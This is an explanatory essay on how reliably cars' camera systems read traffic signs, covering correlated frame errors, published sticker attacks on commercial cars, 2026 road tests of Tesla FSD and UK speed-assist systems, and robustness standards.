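Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of frames and the car takes a majority vote over 86 frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of 44 or more wrong frames would be less than one in 10^49. But suppose the classifier mislabels 0.1% of frames on 98% of drives. On the other 2%, low sun shines into the lens and it mislabels 95% of frames. The average error rate is still 2%, but the vote now fails on about one drive in 50.

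Real errors are closer to the second case. In the GTSRB series that Groß and colleagues tested, the vote after ten frames was wrong 3.69% of the time. If errors had been independent, at the single-frame rate of 7.89%, the vote would have been wrong at most 0.055% of the time, counting every tie as an error.

Frames of one drive show the same sign in the same light through the same windscreen. At 50 km/h the car moves 46 centimetres between frames, so a sign 40 metres away grows by only 1.2% in width from one frame to the next. A standard formula shows how little the repetition adds. If the errors in any two of n frames have a correlation of c, the frames are worth

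n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent frames for estimating an error rate. With 86 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. In the low-sun example the correlation is 0.9, and the 86 frames are worth 1.1. To estimate how often a car misreads signs, a tester should therefore count drives past different signs, not frames.

Worst-case margins can be combined across frames without assuming independence. If more than half of the frames in a drive are correctly labelled and have margins above r, no change of up to r in each frame can alter the outcome of the majority vote. Proving this for 44 of the 86 frames would be enough. The guarantee covers only that recorded drive, because the next drive will have different frames.

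### From the label to the car's response

A detector has to find the sign before the classifier runs, and other software then tracks it across frames, compares it with a map, and decides what to display or whether to brake. Dong and colleagues connect a classifier's error rate to the whole system with a fault tree, a diagram of which failures must occur together to cause an accident. Suppose a car speeds through a 30 zone only if the classifier misreads the sign (1% of signs), the map fails to correct it (20%) and the driver does not react (30%). If these failures are independent, the car speeds past 0.06% of signs. If the target were 0.01%, the classifier's error rate would have to fall to about 0.17%.

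But the failures may coincide. Maps are most likely to be out of date at roadworks, where temporary signs may also be dirty or crooked. If the map and the driver failed every time the classifier did, the rate would be 1%. Dong and colleagues also point out that there was not yet an agreed way to set such a target for systems that learn from data. One common proposal is to compare them with average human drivers.

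In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested complete commercial systems in four cars. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from popular brands in the United States. Wang and colleagues put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using three published attacks on two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers tried each combination three times.

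Two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested whether attacks transfer between research networks.

The low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that commercial systems have large margins. The attackers didn't know the networks, so their stickers were probably far from the smallest change that would have worked. Three failures in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The cars drove at only 5 mph, so they had about six times as long to recognise each sign as they would have had at 50 km/h.

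Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If a car has m such chances and the attack succeeds with probabilities f₁ to f_m, Wang and colleagues calculate the chance of hiding the sign as

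f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

Making the car see a sign that isn't there takes only one success, so its probability is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m).

An attack that always fails in the first half of a car's approach and always succeeds in the second has an average success rate of 50%. If the car remembers the signs it detects, the attack never hides a real sign, because the car has already detected it by the second half, but it always creates a false one.

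In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested a sticker attack designed with full knowledge of the detector. It hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. Multiplying its success rates for the six 5-metre stretches gives a 0.65% chance of hiding the sign in all six. Wang and colleagues' own estimate of the attack's success, averaged over several speeds and detection times, is 6.6%. Both calculations assume the stretches are independent, although frames a few metres apart probably have much in common. If the successes coincided as much as possible, the chance of hiding the sign in all six stretches would be 10%, the lowest of the six rates.

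Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance to the attacks. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks on the stop sign, and the car that missed the stop sign has memory. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too.

Memory also changes which margin is relevant. To hide a sign, an attacker has to fool the classifier even in the frame where its margin is largest as the car approaches. If the car stores the first label it assigns, an attacker who wants a false reading may need to fool it only in the frame where the margin is smallest. The average margin over all frames doesn't measure how hard either attack is.

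### When one network drives the car

Some cars use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Tesla describes its driver-assistance system, FSD, this way. Such a network does not have to label signs, so the definition of the margin does not apply to it without changes.

A tester could define the margin by a change in driving instead of a change of label. For example, the margin could be the smallest change to the video that makes the car pass a 30 km/h sign at more than 35 km/h. This definition requires a tolerance, here 5 km/h, and the result also depends on traffic and on the car's speed before the sign. If the car already passes the sign at more than 35 km/h in the unaltered video, the margin is zero.

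A search could still find upper bounds on this margin, but lower bounds would be much harder to prove. A single colour frame of 1,280 by 960 pixels has 3.7 million values, 1,200 times as many as a 32-by-32 sign image, and the input may include many frames from several cameras. The car's response also changes what its cameras record next, so a complete test needs a simulator that updates the images. A separate sign classifier inside the car may have large margins, but they are evidence about the driving only if the driving network uses the classifier's labels.

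### What went wrong on the road in 2026

Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports a test by Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. Over three days in July, the group drove about 400 kilometres in Belgium using FSD, Tesla's driver-supervised system. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested, averaging 44 km/h.

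The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50. The mistake therefore seems to have arisen after sign recognition, perhaps when the software combined the sign with other information, so larger margins would not have prevented it.

The group has a clear position, and a three-day test around Brussels cannot establish a rate for Europe. Tesla did not respond to questions about the test, but says in its own study that cars using FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April and said it would consider the Belgian report. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself.

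An account of 100 days with the same system, published by the University of Queensland (2026), describes another error of this kind. The drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones. On one occasion, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening. A car can apply the wrong limit even when its classifier reads such a sign correctly.

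British tests of intelligent speed assistance, which displays the current speed limit and warns the driver, show how much the results depend on the way errors are counted. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a vehicle-testing organisation, counted errors both by distance and by change of limit. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* names the best and worst of the three cars.

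| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Suppose a route has one motorway stretch of 81 kilometres and 19 town stretches of one kilometre each. A car that displays the wrong limit on five of the town stretches displays the correct limit over 95% of the distance but on only 75% of the stretches. Measuring by distance is a choice of operational profile that gives most of the weight to long roads where the limit rarely changes.

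The three cars also displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which are not legal limits on British roads. Some of the low ones may be correct readings of real signs on private land, but 100 mph is more likely to be a misreading. Thatcham recommends filtering out impossible limits. If the classifier then chooses among the remaining classes, the margin of a correct decision cannot shrink, because there are fewer wrong classes to choose from.

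The next table separates errors that a margin could have predicted from those it could not.

| Error | Could a margin have predicted it? |
|---|---|
| Haze, dim light or noise changes the label of a visible sign | Yes, if measured for that kind of change |
| A sticker or shadow changes the label | Yes, if measured on the physical sign from the relevant distances |
| The detector crops the sign badly | Partly, if the tester also varies the crop |
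| A lorry hides the sign, or dirt covers the camera | No, because the classifier receives no readable sign |
| The sign applies to another lane, an exit or a private road | No, because the label is correct |
| The limit applies only at certain times | No, unless the time is part of the label |
| The map or later software overrides a correct label | No |

In *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*, Menon (2026) mentions a covered sign or camera as one of the ordinary reasons for failure. If dirt covers only part of the sign, a margin measured in covered area can still help.

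The published British results don't show how many errors belong to each row. The best classifiers label more than 99% of GTSRB pictures correctly, while the best car in the British tests displayed the right limit after only 90.3% of changes. The comparison is loose, because the cars also used maps and encountered signs in conditions that GTSRB lacks, but it suggests that misclassified clear pictures account for only a small part of the problem.

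### What standards and approval rules require

No standard or rule discussed here sets a required margin, either in grey levels or in any other unit.

**ISO/IEC 24029-2** (2023) covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, including the verifiers described earlier. It explains how to state a robustness property, define the range of inputs and choose a method of proof. A tester can use it to check a required margin, such as 3 grey levels, but has to supply that figure.

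ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part of the car has broken, such as a camera system misreading a sign in low sun. Manufacturers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria they set and justify themselves. They must also consider dangerous situations they have not yet identified.

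ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. The manufacturer derives the component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then supports them with evidence about the data, the tests and the system's performance in use. A measured margin can be part of that evidence.

The European Union's rules on intelligent speed assistance require a road test of the system's output. According to Autocar, a car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of a 250-mile (about 400 km) route and display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. Both cars in the British table would have met the distance requirement. Auto Express reports that the technology is mandatory on new models in the EU and Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, although both accounts of the British tests describe it as mandatory throughout the UK.

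Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, describes in *On-road driving* a change in 2026 from a 100-kilometre test route to one of 2,000 kilometres in at least three European countries. A longer route includes more kinds of sign, but one drive still gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a car displayed the right limit after 180 of 200 changes, its true success rate could lie between about 85% and 94%, even if the errors were independent. In its protocol for lorries, Euro NCAP states that the test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence.

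A manufacturer can derive a required margin for one condition from the hazards it lists under ISO 21448. Suppose the car must read signs 50 metres away in uniform fog with a visibility of 300 metres. The earlier fog formula gives a haze density of 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39, so the classifier needs a haze margin of about 0.40 on signs at that distance. On sign 114 from the DeepCert experiments, network A would pass with a margin of 0.451, and network B would fail with 0.225. A universal required margin would be hard to justify, because a margin in grey levels isn't directly comparable across resolutions and is a poor guide to performance in bad weather.
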